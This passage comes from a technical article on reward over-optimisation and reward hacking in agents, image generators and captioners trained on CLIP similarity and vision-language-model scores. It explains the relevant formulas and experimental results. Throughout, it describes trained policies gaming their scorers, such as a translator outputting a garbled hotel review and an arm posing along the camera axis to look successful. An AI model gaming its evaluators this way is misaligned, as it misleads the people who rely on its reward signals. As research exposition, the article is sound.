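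$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how much the outputs of the trained policy $\pi$ differ in probability from those of the starting model. It is zero when the two are identical. The policy that maximises this objective gives each output $y$ a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\, \exp\!\big(r(y)/\lambda\big)$$

A smaller $\lambda$ means a weaker penalty and more optimisation. For the invented scores above, the formula gives these results:

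| Penalty strength λ | Average score | Successes | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.201 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.02 | 0.279 | 4.1% | 68% |
| 0.015 | 0.303 | 4.6% | 90% |
| 0.01 | 0.309 | 3.5% | 96% |
| 0.005 | 0.310 | 1.3% | 99% |
| 0.002 | 0.310 | 0.07% | 99.9% |

The average score rises throughout, so a designer who looked only at the reward would not notice that the success rate peaks and then falls below its starting value. Once λ drops below 0.01, almost the only change is that false positives replace successes, for a gain of 0.01 each.

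### Over-optimisation in experiments

This rise and fall is known as over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments of so many outputs would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's preferences between pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked its gold score.

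The gold score rose at first and later fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they found that two formulas fitted the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The first formula is for best-of-$n$, which means generating $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, and the second is for reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to $n$ = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores.

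Random error alone would not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true value plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. Selecting for high scores then partly selects for noise that happens to raise the score, but the expected true value still rises with the score. If the noise varies as much as the true value, on average half of any gain in score is a gain in true value.

Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may give longer answers higher scores even after extra length stops helping.

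*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these labels. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

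$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $n$ random draws from a bell curve improves only as $\sqrt{2 \log n}$. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles $\log M$, which raises the limit by about 40%. Letting $K$ grow much faster than $\log M$ brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. In the experiments, $\log M$ without the square root fitted almost as well in several settings, but growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse.

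These experiments all concern learning from preferences, so they are closer to scorers such as PickScore than to a plain CLIP cosine. A cosine could show the same rise and fall, as in the table above, but its constants would have to be measured separately. Because the experiments use gold models, they also leave out errors in human judgment. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it.

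### When small differences become large rewards

GRPO can amplify small scoring errors because it calculates each output's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the output's score, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Many versions add a small constant $\delta$ to the standard deviation to prevent division by zero.

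Suppose four images have cosines of 0.311, 0.312, 0.313 and 0.316 with the prompt. Their mean is 0.313 and their standard deviation is about 0.0019. Ignoring $\delta$, their advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 would give the same advantages. The exact figures depend on details that *OR Else* (2026) points out. Dividing by $n - 1$ instead of $n$ when computing the standard deviation gives advantages from −0.93 to 1.39, and a $\delta$ of 0.0001 would lower the top advantage from 1.60 to 1.52.

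Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the order within a group but changes how much each group counts. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that, without $\delta$, the squared advantages add up to the same total in every group whose scores differ at all. Four nearly identical images therefore influence training as much as a group with one clear success and three clear failures. If the differences between the four are noise, the policy learns only noise from them. Wang and colleagues blame this effect for reward hacking in image generators.

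*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. When the rewards were noisy scores from a learned reward model, this change raised the trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of answer quality, from 57.0% to 61.2%. It made little difference on maths problems, where an answer scored 1 if correct and 0 otherwise.

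A small difference can also be real, as when the images differ only in the colour of the pill, and enlarging it then helps. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, offer a way to judge how fragile such a gap is. They consider reward models that compute a score as $w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is a vector representing the output. The smallest change in $w$ that can flip the sign of an output's advantage is

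$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar{h}\|}$$

where $A_j$ is the output's score minus the group mean, without the division, and $\bar{h}$ is the group's average vector. Outputs with a small $\Delta_j$ then count for less in training. In tests on summarisation and instruction following, this gave the best results in most settings.

The formula also applies to a cosine reward with a fixed goal, because that score is the dot product of the outcome's embedding with the goal's. The image with a cosine of 0.316 scores 0.003 above its group's mean. If its embedding is 0.3 away from the group's average, moving the goal's embedding by 0.01 in the worst direction would flip the sign of that difference. Two wordings of the goal with a cosine of 0.99995 are 0.01 apart, so a slight rephrasing of the prompt could determine whether training makes this image more or less likely.

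### Four failures and how to tell them apart

If an agent earns a high reward for taking the blue pill, the cause may be the encoder, the score, the policy's search or the instruction.

The encoder may not represent the pill's colour. A designer can test this by collecting pairs of outcomes that differ only in colour and training a linear classifier on their embeddings. If the classifier does no better than chance on new pairs, reweighting the embedding is unlikely to help, and the encoder needs more training or a replacement.

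The encoder may represent the colour while the cosine gives it too little weight, so a classifier can identify the colour from the embedding but the score barely changes with it. Koishigarina and colleagues found this in CLIP using images of coloured shapes. A classifier could identify each object's colour from the image embeddings, but choosing the caption by cosine was right little more often than chance. A designer can test for this by changing one thing at a time. If a blue pill lowers the score by 0.01 and dim lighting by 0.03, the policy gains more from better lighting than from taking the right pill. A learned adjustment to the embeddings may be enough to fix this.

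The policy may also find unusual outputs whose high scores don't reflect their quality. Ordinary test examples can't reveal this, so testing for it requires optimising against the score and then checking the top-scoring outputs with human judges or an unrelated metric.

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained an English-to-German translation system to maximise BLEURT, a neural network that scores translations against a reference. The system began to translate unrelated sentences as a garbled hotel review. Two almost identical versions of the review made up more than a third of its output on 3,003 test sentences. The system's BLEURT score rose by 15%, while its score on BLEU, which counts strings of words shared with the reference, fell to zero. The review had a BLEURT score of 0.87 even when the reference was "123".

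Yan and colleagues traced the review to the translation training data, which contained so many hotel reviews that the system could easily produce such sentences. BLEURT did not penalise them. Training on BERTScore caused no such collapse, and the other metrics stayed roughly level or improved. But that training stopped making progress after a few steps, so it is weak evidence that BERTScore would withstand longer optimisation.

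Finally, the instruction may not state what the designer wanted. An agent told to "take the red pill" might smash the medicine cabinet to reach it. A designer can test for this by showing people the instruction and the outcome. If they agree that the outcome matches the words but the designer still objects, a better encoder won't help.

Only the incomplete instruction is misspecification in the sense used here, because even a perfect measure of how well outcomes match the text could favour the wrong outcome. The other three are errors in measuring that match. They lead to reward hacking when a policy earns reward because of them without doing what the designer intended.

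*Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching tool for reinforcement learning, tests for misspecification differently, by computing the best policy under the reward as written. When a small grid world gave a reward of +20 for falling into a pit, the best policy was to go to the nearest pit, and the trained agent did so in all ten runs. By this test, a cosine formula that scores the blue pill higher is also misspecified, even if the instruction is clear.

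Designers can't compute the best policy for an image generator or a robot, but they can make an example of the intended outcome by hand and compare its score with that of the policy's output. If the example scores higher, the policy has failed to find the better outcome. If it scores lower, the reward function scores the wrong outcome higher, and more training is likely to make things worse.

### What limits the damage

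The penalty for moving away from the starting model helps because it keeps the policy close to outputs on which the score is more reliable. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, a language model began with a true reward of 16.4, as measured by a larger reward model. Training without a penalty lowered this reward to 9.2, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.8.

Stopping training early may work as well as penalising the policy for moving away from the starting model. When Gao and colleagues varied the strength of this penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier but didn't raise its peak, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

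For agents that take many steps, the usual penalty can miss large changes in behaviour because it compares the policies' choices one step at a time. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy to give insulin to simulated patients with diabetes, using a reward that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at each step hardly changed the individual choices, but over time it moved patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

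They proposed penalising differences in how often the two policies reach each situation, and using the chi-squared divergence, which punishes rare situations more heavily than KL does. The true reward, which is better when closer to zero, was −72.6 for the base policy and −599 after training without a penalty. The usual KL penalty brought it back to −73.4, and the new penalty raised it to −47.6. Training directly on the true reward reached −43.4. For each penalty, they chose the best strength by looking at the true reward, which a designer who has only the proxy can't do.

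Early stopping has the same problem. In the table above, the average score doesn't show when the success rate peaks, so the designer needs another measure to decide when to stop, such as human judgments of a sample of outputs.

Neither method adds a distinction that the score lacks or fills in what an incomplete instruction leaves out. Under the penalised objective, two outcomes with equal scores keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the starting model, however strong the penalty is. For example, if the blue and red pills score the same and the starting model takes the blue one nine times as often as the red one, the trained policy will too.

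Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if very large scoring errors are common enough, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying very close to the starting model and being no more useful than it. The policy only has to produce a few outputs with enormous scores. A cosine reward avoids this extreme failure because it can't exceed 1. But the scores in the table were also bounded, and a difference of 0.01 was enough to replace nearly all the successes with false positives.

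## What happens when robots and game agents are trained on similarity rewards?

Similarity rewards have worked best on tasks where a single picture shows whether the agent has succeeded. Rocamonde and colleagues used one to teach a simulated humanoid robot eight poses. They described each pose in one sentence, such as "a humanoid robot standing up, with both arms raised", and used the first sentence they tried. Training lasted 10 million steps per pose, in episodes of 100 steps. The only reward was the CLIP cosine similarity between the sentence and a rendered picture of the robot's body.

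One of the researchers then watched 100 episodes per pose and recorded how long the robot held it. An episode counted as a success if the robot was in the right pose for at least half of the steps.

| Pose | Successful episodes |
|---|---|
| Kneeling | 100% |
| Lotus position | 100% |
| Standing up | 100% |
| Arms raised | 100% |
| Side splits | 100% |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Arms crossed | 0% |
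| Standing on one leg | 0% |

Rocamonde and colleagues call this way of judging very basic and possibly biased, and they put videos of the robots online. Still, a lenient judge is unlikely to explain results as far apart as 100% and 0%.

They suspect that standing on one leg failed because of the physics, since the simulated robot has round feet and balancing on one of them may be impossible. They blame CLIP for the failure of the two arm poses, since a robot with its arms crossed looks much like one that is just standing. If they are right, the robot earned most of the reward by standing up, and crossing its arms would have added little. A designer could check this by manually posing the robot with its arms crossed and seeing whether that pose scores higher than the trained robot's.

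The results also depended on how the simulator drew the scene. With the original colours, the robot knelt successfully in 36% of episodes. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a fixed camera with a better view raised it to 100%. CLIP learned from pictures on the web, and the plain simulator looks unlike most of them.

A simpler task, driving a car up a mountain, shows that graphics can matter even when the reward is highest in the right place. With the default graphics, CLIP's reward peaked near the top of the mountain but rose so unevenly along the way that the agent never learned to get there. After Rocamonde and colleagues added a mountain texture and used a second, neutral sentence to filter the image embedding, the agent succeeded every time for most filter strengths.

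### Will larger models fix the failures?

The robot learned to kneel only when the reward came from ViT-bigG-14, the largest of four CLIP models. Its success rate was 100% with that model and 0% with each of the three smaller ones. In early experiments with smaller models, the team saw behaviour that looked like reward hacking, which disappeared with larger models.

The reward itself improved much more gradually. A person labelled pictures of the robot as kneeling or not kneeling, and Rocamonde and colleagues computed the correlation $\rho$ between these labels and each model's rewards. They converted it into a distance:

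$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for a reward that follows the labels perfectly and 0.71 for one that is unrelated to them. It fell smoothly as the models grew, even where success jumped from 0% to 100%. The pictures came from agents trained with the largest model, so they may not include the poses that a smaller model would wrongly reward, which an agent trained on that model would find.

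Rocamonde and colleagues expect more capable models to remove most of the failures they saw, but they think instructions that leave out part of what the person wants will become a bigger problem as tasks get more complex. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FuRL*, are less optimistic. They call similarity rewards "fuzzy", meaning right about the general scene but unreliable about details. They argue that a larger model can reduce the fuzziness but probably not eliminate it, because the model never trained on the task.

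Later experiments have done little to settle this, since many of them use smaller models. *MVR* (2026), for example, compares its reward, which is based on the similarity between videos and text, with a version of Rocamonde and colleagues' method that runs on ViT-H-14, one of the model sizes that failed to teach kneeling. Poor results from such a baseline don't show how the largest model would have performed. The best evidence against relying on scale comes from outside robotics, where Alhamoud and colleagues found that larger CLIP models handled negation no better than smaller ones.

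### Instructions with several steps

A single picture can show a pose, but many instructions involve a change or an order of events. Huang and colleagues describe two ways cosine similarity fails on such instructions.

They call it "state entanglement" when a score depends on shared words rather than on the state the agent ends up in, as with the red and blue pills.

"Composition insensitivity" means that a score does not depend on whether the agent did all the steps or did them in order. For the instruction "turn off the machinery, then perform maintenance", a score based only on which actions took place would give full reward to an agent that repairs the machine while it is running and then turns it off.

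To test for these problems, Huang and colleagues took recordings of expert play with matching instructions and altered them so they no longer matched. They played the frames backwards or added "do not" to the instruction. They also joined two recordings and their instructions, then swapped the two halves of either the combined recording or the combined instruction, or cut one half off. The altered pairs still got high scores, even though the researchers had fine-tuned the CLIP encoders on the games, using similar altered pairs as negatives.

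They then trained agents in three games. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft, and Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari adventure in which rewards are rare. In the Minigrid task, the agent has to visit objects in several rooms in the right order. Each agent got a walkthrough, one instruction at a time. A reward called Pixl2R compared the current instruction with the latest frame, and another called ELLM- compared it with what had changed over the agent's recent steps. For comparison, some agents got a curiosity reward, which is given for seeing something new and uses no instructions.

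| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Curiosity | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R and curiosity | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| ELLM- and curiosity | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

The scores combine each agent's success rates on the separate subtasks. In Minigrid and Crafter, the similarity rewards did worse than both the curiosity reward and no added reward. Adding them to the curiosity reward cancelled much of its benefit. The scores for Montezuma's Revenge are too close together to conclude much from, since none of the agents got far.

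These were hard conditions for a similarity reward. Minigrid's objects are abstract shapes, which CLIP recognizes poorly. In Crafter, the walkthrough held the agents back because it was a fixed list with no instructions for responding to a zombie attack. On held-out expert recordings, about 98% of the matches that the Crafter reward models accepted were correct, so poor accuracy on the test data doesn't explain why the agents did badly. The reason is probably that they got into situations that experts never get into.

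A map of where the agents earned rewards in Montezuma's Revenge supports this. They earned them across large areas of the screen, even for falling off cliffs. The system also moved on to the next instruction once the rewards for the current one added up to 2, so an agent could skip an instruction by collecting many small rewards.

### Are false positives worse than false negatives?

Huang and colleagues think that rewarding the wrong behaviour does more harm than failing to reward the right behaviour. To test this without CLIP's other weaknesses, they computed rewards for Montezuma's Revenge from the agent's exact position. Each agent had to leave through a particular door and also received a curiosity reward.

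| Instruction reward | Agents that reached the exit |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Accurate | 100% |
| Small rewards for being near a target | 73.3% |
| Rewards for the steps in any order | 16.7% |

The agents with no instruction reward earned nothing for following the walkthrough, but they all reached the exit. The agents that could earn rewards in any order kept heading for the door, which was the last step, without first fetching the key that opens it. Completing every step would still have earned them the most, but the rewards along the way were enough to keep them from discovering how.

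In another test, they removed the rewards for some percentage of the subgoals or added small rewards to the same percentage of the map. The added rewards did more damage. This comparison is less informative because 20% of a few subgoals and 20% of a whole map are different amounts of error.

They also give a theoretical argument, which treats the added reward as an estimate $h(s)$ of how much reward the agent can still earn from state $s$. The correct value, for an agent that acts perfectly, is $V^*(s)$. A false positive makes $h$ too high and a false negative makes it too low. The agent learns from a mixture of the game's reward and $h$, and a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1 sets the mixture, with less weight on $h$ as $\beta$ rises. The part of the agent's shortfall that comes from learning on this mixture is the bias, and a result from earlier work limits it:

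$$\text{Bias} \le (1-\beta)\gamma \left( \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (\beta\gamma)^{t-1} \big(V^*(s_t) - h(s_t)\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} \big(h(s_t) - \tilde{V}^*(s_t)\big)\Big] \right)$$

Here $\tilde{V}^*$ is the best value an agent can achieve under the mixed reward. The first sum adds up how far $h$ is too low along the path of the perfect policy $\pi^*$. The second adds up how far $h$ is too high along the path of the trained policy $\pi$. This difference in paths makes false positives dangerous, because training draws $\pi$ towards states where $h$ is high, so the agent visits overrated states more often.

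The second sum can't be positive if $h$ is "pessimistic", which means that in every state

$$h(s) \le \max_a \big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\, h(s') \,\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Huang and colleagues show that overestimating a single state can break this condition, and conclude that false positives loosen the limit on the bias while false negatives leave it in place.

The conclusion about false negatives is too strong, because some of them also break the condition. Suppose an agent goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where it receives a reward of 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the correct values of states 1 and 2 are 0.9 and 1. Let $h$ be 0.8 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, where the scorer missed the agent's progress. The condition fails in state 1 because 0.8 is greater than 0.9 × 0 = 0. With $\beta = 0.5$, $\tilde{V}^*$ in state 1 is 0.45, so the second sum gains a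 positive term even though $h$ never exceeds the correct value.

By this argument, missing every reward is safe, because $h = 0$ everywhere is pessimistic, but missing only some may not be. A looser limit on the bias also doesn't prove slower learning. The experiments with exact positions are therefore better evidence than the theorem. They support the cautious design of Huang and colleagues' reward, BiMI, which the agent receives only once per instruction and only for very high scores.

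### Close to the handle without touching it

Similarity scores can also miss whether a robot has touched something. Fu and colleagues studied a simulated robot arm on ten tasks from Meta-World, a standard manipulation benchmark. They ran an expert controller that pressed a button from above and plotted the cosine between the instruction and the camera image at each step. The score should have risen as the arm approached and pressed the button, but it followed the arm's progress only loosely. *MARVL* (2026) plots rewards for the same task and also cites them as an example of misalignment.

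Robot arms trained with the similarity reward sometimes went to the right place without doing the task. In the window task, the arm moved close to the window but never touched the handle. In the door task, it moved towards where the gripper would be after opening the door, which matches part of the goal scene. It didn't touch the handle there either, so the door stayed shut.

With a similarity reward alone, the arm solved none of the ten tasks. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, it succeeded 37% of the time on average. When Fu and colleagues added a similarity reward from LIV, a model that adapts CLIP to robotics, the average fell to 28%. With a similarity reward from plain CLIP instead, it was 38%. Neither similarity reward helped overall, but the drop from 37% to 28% is not firm evidence of harm because they trained only five agents per task. On the door task, adding the LIV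 reward reduced success from 50% to 0%.

Their own method, FuRL, keeps the embeddings fixed and trains a small network on top of each encoder. It uses a loss that is zero only when an image from a successful attempt, $o^+$, scores higher than one from a failed attempt, $o^-$, by a margin $\delta$:

$$\ell = \max\big(0,\; r(o^-) - r(o^+) + \delta\big)$$

This requires at least one success to learn from, and an arm stuck beside a door never has one. FuRL therefore has the agent take turns with a second agent that ignores the similarity reward. Taking turns raised the average success rate from 28% to 54% without changing the score. Training the small networks raised it to 70%, and adding a picture of the goal raised it to 76%, so about half of the improvement came from better exploration. FuRL also needs a signal that reports when the task is done, and avoiding that need is one of the main reasons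 to use a similarity reward.

### Asking a model instead of measuring similarity

Newer vision-language models can answer questions about images. Instead of computing a cosine, a designer can ask such a model which of two images is closer to the goal, or ask it for a score. The model processes the instruction and the images together, so it can look for the detail that the instruction mentions.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-AR3L*, compared the two approaches on ten tasks, the last four in Minecraft. For each task, they asked each model 100 times which of two images was closer to the goal. They also trained agents on CLIP rewards and on rewards from two methods that learn from a question-answering model's choices, the earlier RL-VLM-F and their own VLM-AR3L. In both methods, a smaller network learns to imitate the choices, so the large model doesn't have to judge every step.

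| Task | Correct choices, CLIP | Correct choices, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Agent success, CLIP | Agent success, RL-VLM-F | Agent success, VLM-AR3L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 67% | 91% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Straighten Rope | 54% | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pass Water | 48% | 70% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Soccer | 56% | 87% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sweep Into | 47% | 87% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
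| Drawer Open | 7% | 84% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Combat Spider | 50% | 82% | 59% | 53% | 85% |
| Milk Cow | 62% | 78% | 37% | 50% | 95% |
| Shear Sheep | 64% | 80% | 40% | 47% | 70% |
| Hunt Cow | 59% | 76% | 2% | 29% | 52% |

CLIP chose correctly 51% of the time on average, no better than guessing, while Gemini was right 82% of the time. On the drawer task, CLIP chose the wrong image almost every time. Agents trained on rewards from MineCLIP, the version of CLIP trained on Minecraft videos, did worse than those trained with plain CLIP in three of the four Minecraft tasks.

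Yet agents trained with CLIP learned to straighten a rope and to play soccer perfectly, though CLIP's choices were correct only 54% and 56% of the time. A reward can get many comparisons wrong and still be highest at the goal, which may be enough on an easy task. Chance also affects the results, because Chen and colleagues trained three agents per task and tested the best saved version of each. CLIP's scores of 67% and 33% probably mean that two of the three agents succeeded in one case and one in the other.

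Being able to answer questions isn't enough by itself. Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, also chose correctly 51% of the time on average, and most of the other smaller models scored between 59% and 68%.

VLM-AR3L did better than RL-VLM-F on all four Minecraft tasks, probably because it also rewards progress. Its second network, $F$, compares the current image $s_t$ with one from $k$ steps earlier. The agent earns 1 if

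$$F(s_t, s_{t-k}) > \tau \quad \text{and} \quad F(s_{t-k}, s_t) < 1 - \tau$$

where $F(a, b)$ is the estimated probability that $a$ is closer to the goal than $b$, and $\tau$ is a confidence threshold. It loses 1 if the network is equally confident that the agent has moved backwards, and earns nothing otherwise. Unlike a cosine, this comparison has a direction.

Chen and colleagues show why direction matters by training an agent to keep moving clockwise around a ring. No position on the ring is closer to the goal than any other, so an agent can't learn the task from a reward that scores single images. The cosine between one image and a sentence has this limitation too, however good the encoder is. An agent trained with the progress reward learned the task.

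Other comparisons are less one-sided. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) got better results for two similarity rewards than the original RL-VLM-F experiments had reported, and worse results for RL-VLM-F on the soccer task. In *Training-free Generation of Temporally Consistent Rewards from VLMs* (2025), RL-VLM-F performed poorly on tasks with discrete actions, which may make it harder to tell which of two images is better.

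*Reward-Zero* (2026) compared CLIP with methods in which a vision-language model first describes the scene in words. CLIP recognised 13 of 18 steps forward and the best description method recognised 12, which is effectively a tie. But CLIP took only about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with about 2 seconds for the vision-language model, which makes it fast enough to use at every step of training.

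### An arm that lined up with the camera

Students in a Stanford course compared the two kinds of reward in 2025. In a small grid world, CLIP gave its highest reward to the correct square, but the other squares all scored between about 0.53 and 0.58, so the agent had almost no guidance on which way to go and never succeeded. An agent trained with the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a question-answering model, succeeded every time. In a taxi-driving game, the success rate was 0% with CLIP and 93% with Gemma. The comparison favours the question-answering models, because the students could give them 10 to 16 example pictures with hand-chosen scores, while CLIP had only sentences. The students also found that agents can exploit question-answering models.

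They then used Gemma to train a simulated robot arm to move its gripper to a red target. Before training, they compared Gemma's scores with the gripper's real distance from the target. The scores tracked distance across the image but not depth. The correlation between score and closeness was 0.6 when the gripper was to one side of the target, as seen by the camera, and −0.2 when it was in front of or behind the target.

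The trained arm exploited this. In more than 80% of trials, the gripper ended up in a narrow corridor along the camera's line of sight, where it seemed to be at the target without having reached it. Only 7% of trials succeeded. The robotic hand that learned to look as if it had grasped a ball did the same thing, but with human judges instead of Gemma.

Using a front view for half of the training and a side view for the other half raised success to 41%. The gripper's positions no longer clustered along one line, because a position that looks right from the front usually looks wrong from the side. The students did not repeat the experiment with CLIP, and they had time for only a few runs. Even so, the result shows that replacing the cosine with a question doesn't recover information missing from the picture.

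### What robotics uses now

Robotics research has largely moved from plain similarity to models that estimate how far a task has progressed. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this change from CLIP scores, through rewards learned from preferences, to large vision-language models. It describes the scores of models not trained for the task as a "semantic prior", a rough indication of what fits the instruction rather than a calibrated measure of progress. It also notes that a single image may not show how far a task has progressed, because identical scenes can follow different histories. Many newer models therefore take a sequence of images.

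Some of these methods still need no extra training. In *TOPReward* (2026), the reward is the probability that a vision-language model assigns to the answer "true" when asked whether the robot has completed the task, so a yes-or-no question gives a graded signal. The paper also introduces a benchmark of 130 real manipulation tasks, labeled with the progress made at each point.

Other groups train a model specifically to judge robots. *RoboReward* (2026) tested how accurately 22 vision-language models rate a robot's final progress from 1 to 5 on video. The project's own model, with 8 billion parameters, had the smallest average error, at 0.665 points. GPT-5 mini was second at 0.691, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.902. A Gemini model built for robotics ranked eleventh, with an error of 0.906. Even the best model's average error is large enough that a policy could exploit it, and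 because the tests used finished videos, they don't show what happens when a policy is trained to maximize the score.

Learned rewards have their own problems. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of several kinds of reward, including embedding similarity and rewards written as code. Rewards learned from an AI model's preferences worked best, but they were noisy and encouraged some unwanted behaviour. To limit the damage, the work keeps the task's own reward and adds only the change in the learned score $\Phi$ from one state to the next:

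$$r'(s, s') = r(s, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If $\gamma$ is close to 1, the additions over an episode nearly cancel, leaving roughly the difference between the final and initial scores. An agent can't keep collecting reward by staying in a state that $\Phi$ overrates, and an addition of this form doesn't change which policy is best. This protection works only when the task already has its own reward.

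Similarity rewards remain in use where speed matters, and some researchers are retraining the encoders so that the rewards track progress on the task. *Provable Ordering and Continuity in Vision-Language Pretraining for Generalizable Embodied Agents* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method trained on videos of people performing actions. Earlier models such as LIV match the last frame of a video with the instruction, which fails if the person finishes early and then does something else. The new method instead compares frames with each other. The closer two frames are in time, the more similar their cosines with the instruction should be.

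In their tests, the resulting scores followed the instructions well on several real videos. But this ordering loss uses only the size of the gap between two frames, in time and in cosine. A video played backwards has the same gaps and therefore the same loss, so this part of the training doesn't teach the encoder whether the score should rise as a door opens or as it closes. The encoder has to get that direction from what CLIP had already learned, but reversed recordings were among the pairs that misled the fine-tuned CLIP models in Huang and colleagues' tests.

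## What happens when image generators and captioners are trained on CLIP-based scores?

A CLIP reward can train image captioners as well as image generators. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (Cho, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) used one to get more specific captions. Captioning models usually learn from human-written captions, which tend to mention only the most obvious objects. CLIP learned to match each image with its own caption among thousands of others, so its similarity score should reward the details that set an image apart.

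They trained a model to imitate human captions and then continued with CLIPScore, a plain CLIP similarity, as the only reward. For each image $I$, the model wrote a default caption by taking the most likely word at each step, and another caption by searching more widely. Training changed the probability of the searched caption in proportion to

$$\text{CLIPScore}(I, c_{\text{search}}) - \text{CLIPScore}(I, c_{\text{default}})$$

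so a caption became more likely only if it scored higher than the default.

| Training reward | Right photo found | Match with human captions (CIDEr) | Background words | Object words | Relation words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 21.8% | 110.3 | 11.6% | 13.0% | 19.8% |
| CIDEr | 20.9% | 124.9 | 13.1% | 23.1% | 22.4% |
| CLIPScore | 42.5% | 11.2 | 20.8% | 26.4% | 24.9% |
| CLIPScore and grammar | 35.8% | 71.0 | 21.8% | 25.5% | 27.5% |

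CIDEr counts the strings of words a caption shares with human captions. The "right photo found" column shows how often a search using the caption ranked the correct photo first. For the last three columns, people listed the background, the objects and the relations between them in a separate set of 1,000 images. These columns show how many of those words the captions included.

Searching with captions trained on CLIPScore as the reward retrieved the right photo more often than searching with human captions (42.5% against 29.5%). But the search also used CLIP, so this mainly shows that training raised the score it was meant to raise. The recovered words are better evidence of extra detail, especially about backgrounds. Even this measure is generous, because it doesn't penalize useless words, and the captions contained many. One description of an airport ended "outside a terminal window motion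 position area motionn".

Cho and colleagues blame the bad grammar on CLIP's training, which never required it to model language. That fits what Yuksekgonul and colleagues found about word order. If CLIP gives a jumble of relevant words nearly the same score as a sentence, training on that score does little to keep captions grammatical.

Their repair was to teach CLIP's text encoder about grammar. They damaged human captions by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words, and trained a small network on top of the encoder to estimate the probability $g(c)$ that a caption was grammatical. They fine-tuned the encoder at the same time, still using CLIP's original objective as well. The new reward was

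$$R(I, c) = 2\,\text{CLIPScore}(I, c) + g(c)$$

The airport caption became "a lot of airplanes parked on a wet airport terminal". Searches using the captions returned the right photo less often than before, but still more often than searches using human captions.

Ten people then compared captions for 50 images on each of five criteria. Overall, they preferred the repaired model to the CIDEr-trained one by 51.0% to 30.8%, and to the imitation-only model by 49.0% to 41.8%; the remaining comparisons were ties. On relations between objects, the repaired and imitation-only models were nearly even (44.6% to 44.2%). The raters never saw captions from the model trained on CLIPScore alone, so their approval applies only to the reward with the grammar term.

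### Plain CLIP similarity as a reward for images

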